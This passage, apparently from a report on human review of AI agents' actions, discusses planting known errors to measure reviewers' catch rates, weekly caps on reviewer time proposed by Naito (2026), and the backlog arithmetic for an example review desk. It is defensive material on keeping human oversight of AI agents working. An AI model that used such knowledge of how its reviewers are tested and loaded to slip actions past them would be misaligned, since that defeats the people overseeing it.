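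Reid and colleagues also recommend planting known errors among the requests and measuring what share of them reviewers catch. If one request in 50 at the example desk were a plant, the mean wait would rise from 8 minutes to 8.9. After a month of about 80 plants, a measured catch rate of 80% would still have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Of these controls, only planted errors have had a comparable trial on people reviewing agents' actions. That trial, the study of paid testers, took place in a test environment. Reid and colleagues give no results from a desk that has used load limits or queue alarms.

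Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes a stricter limit for institutions such as patent offices, where anyone can submit AI-written documents. The institution caps the total time reviewers spend each week and carries unfinished work over. Submitters must have a verified person spend extra time for each submission above a set number or complexity. The evidence is theory and a simulation with assumed growth rates, in which the design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only adding capacity.

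Naito proves that the cap limits the reviewers' workload however many documents arrive, but that the backlog still grows without limit if the admitted work exceeds the cap on average. The example desk receives 6.4 hours of work in an eight-hour day. If the organisation capped reviewing at six hours to keep the reviewer alert, the backlog would grow by 24 minutes of work every day until the organisation also admitted fewer requests.
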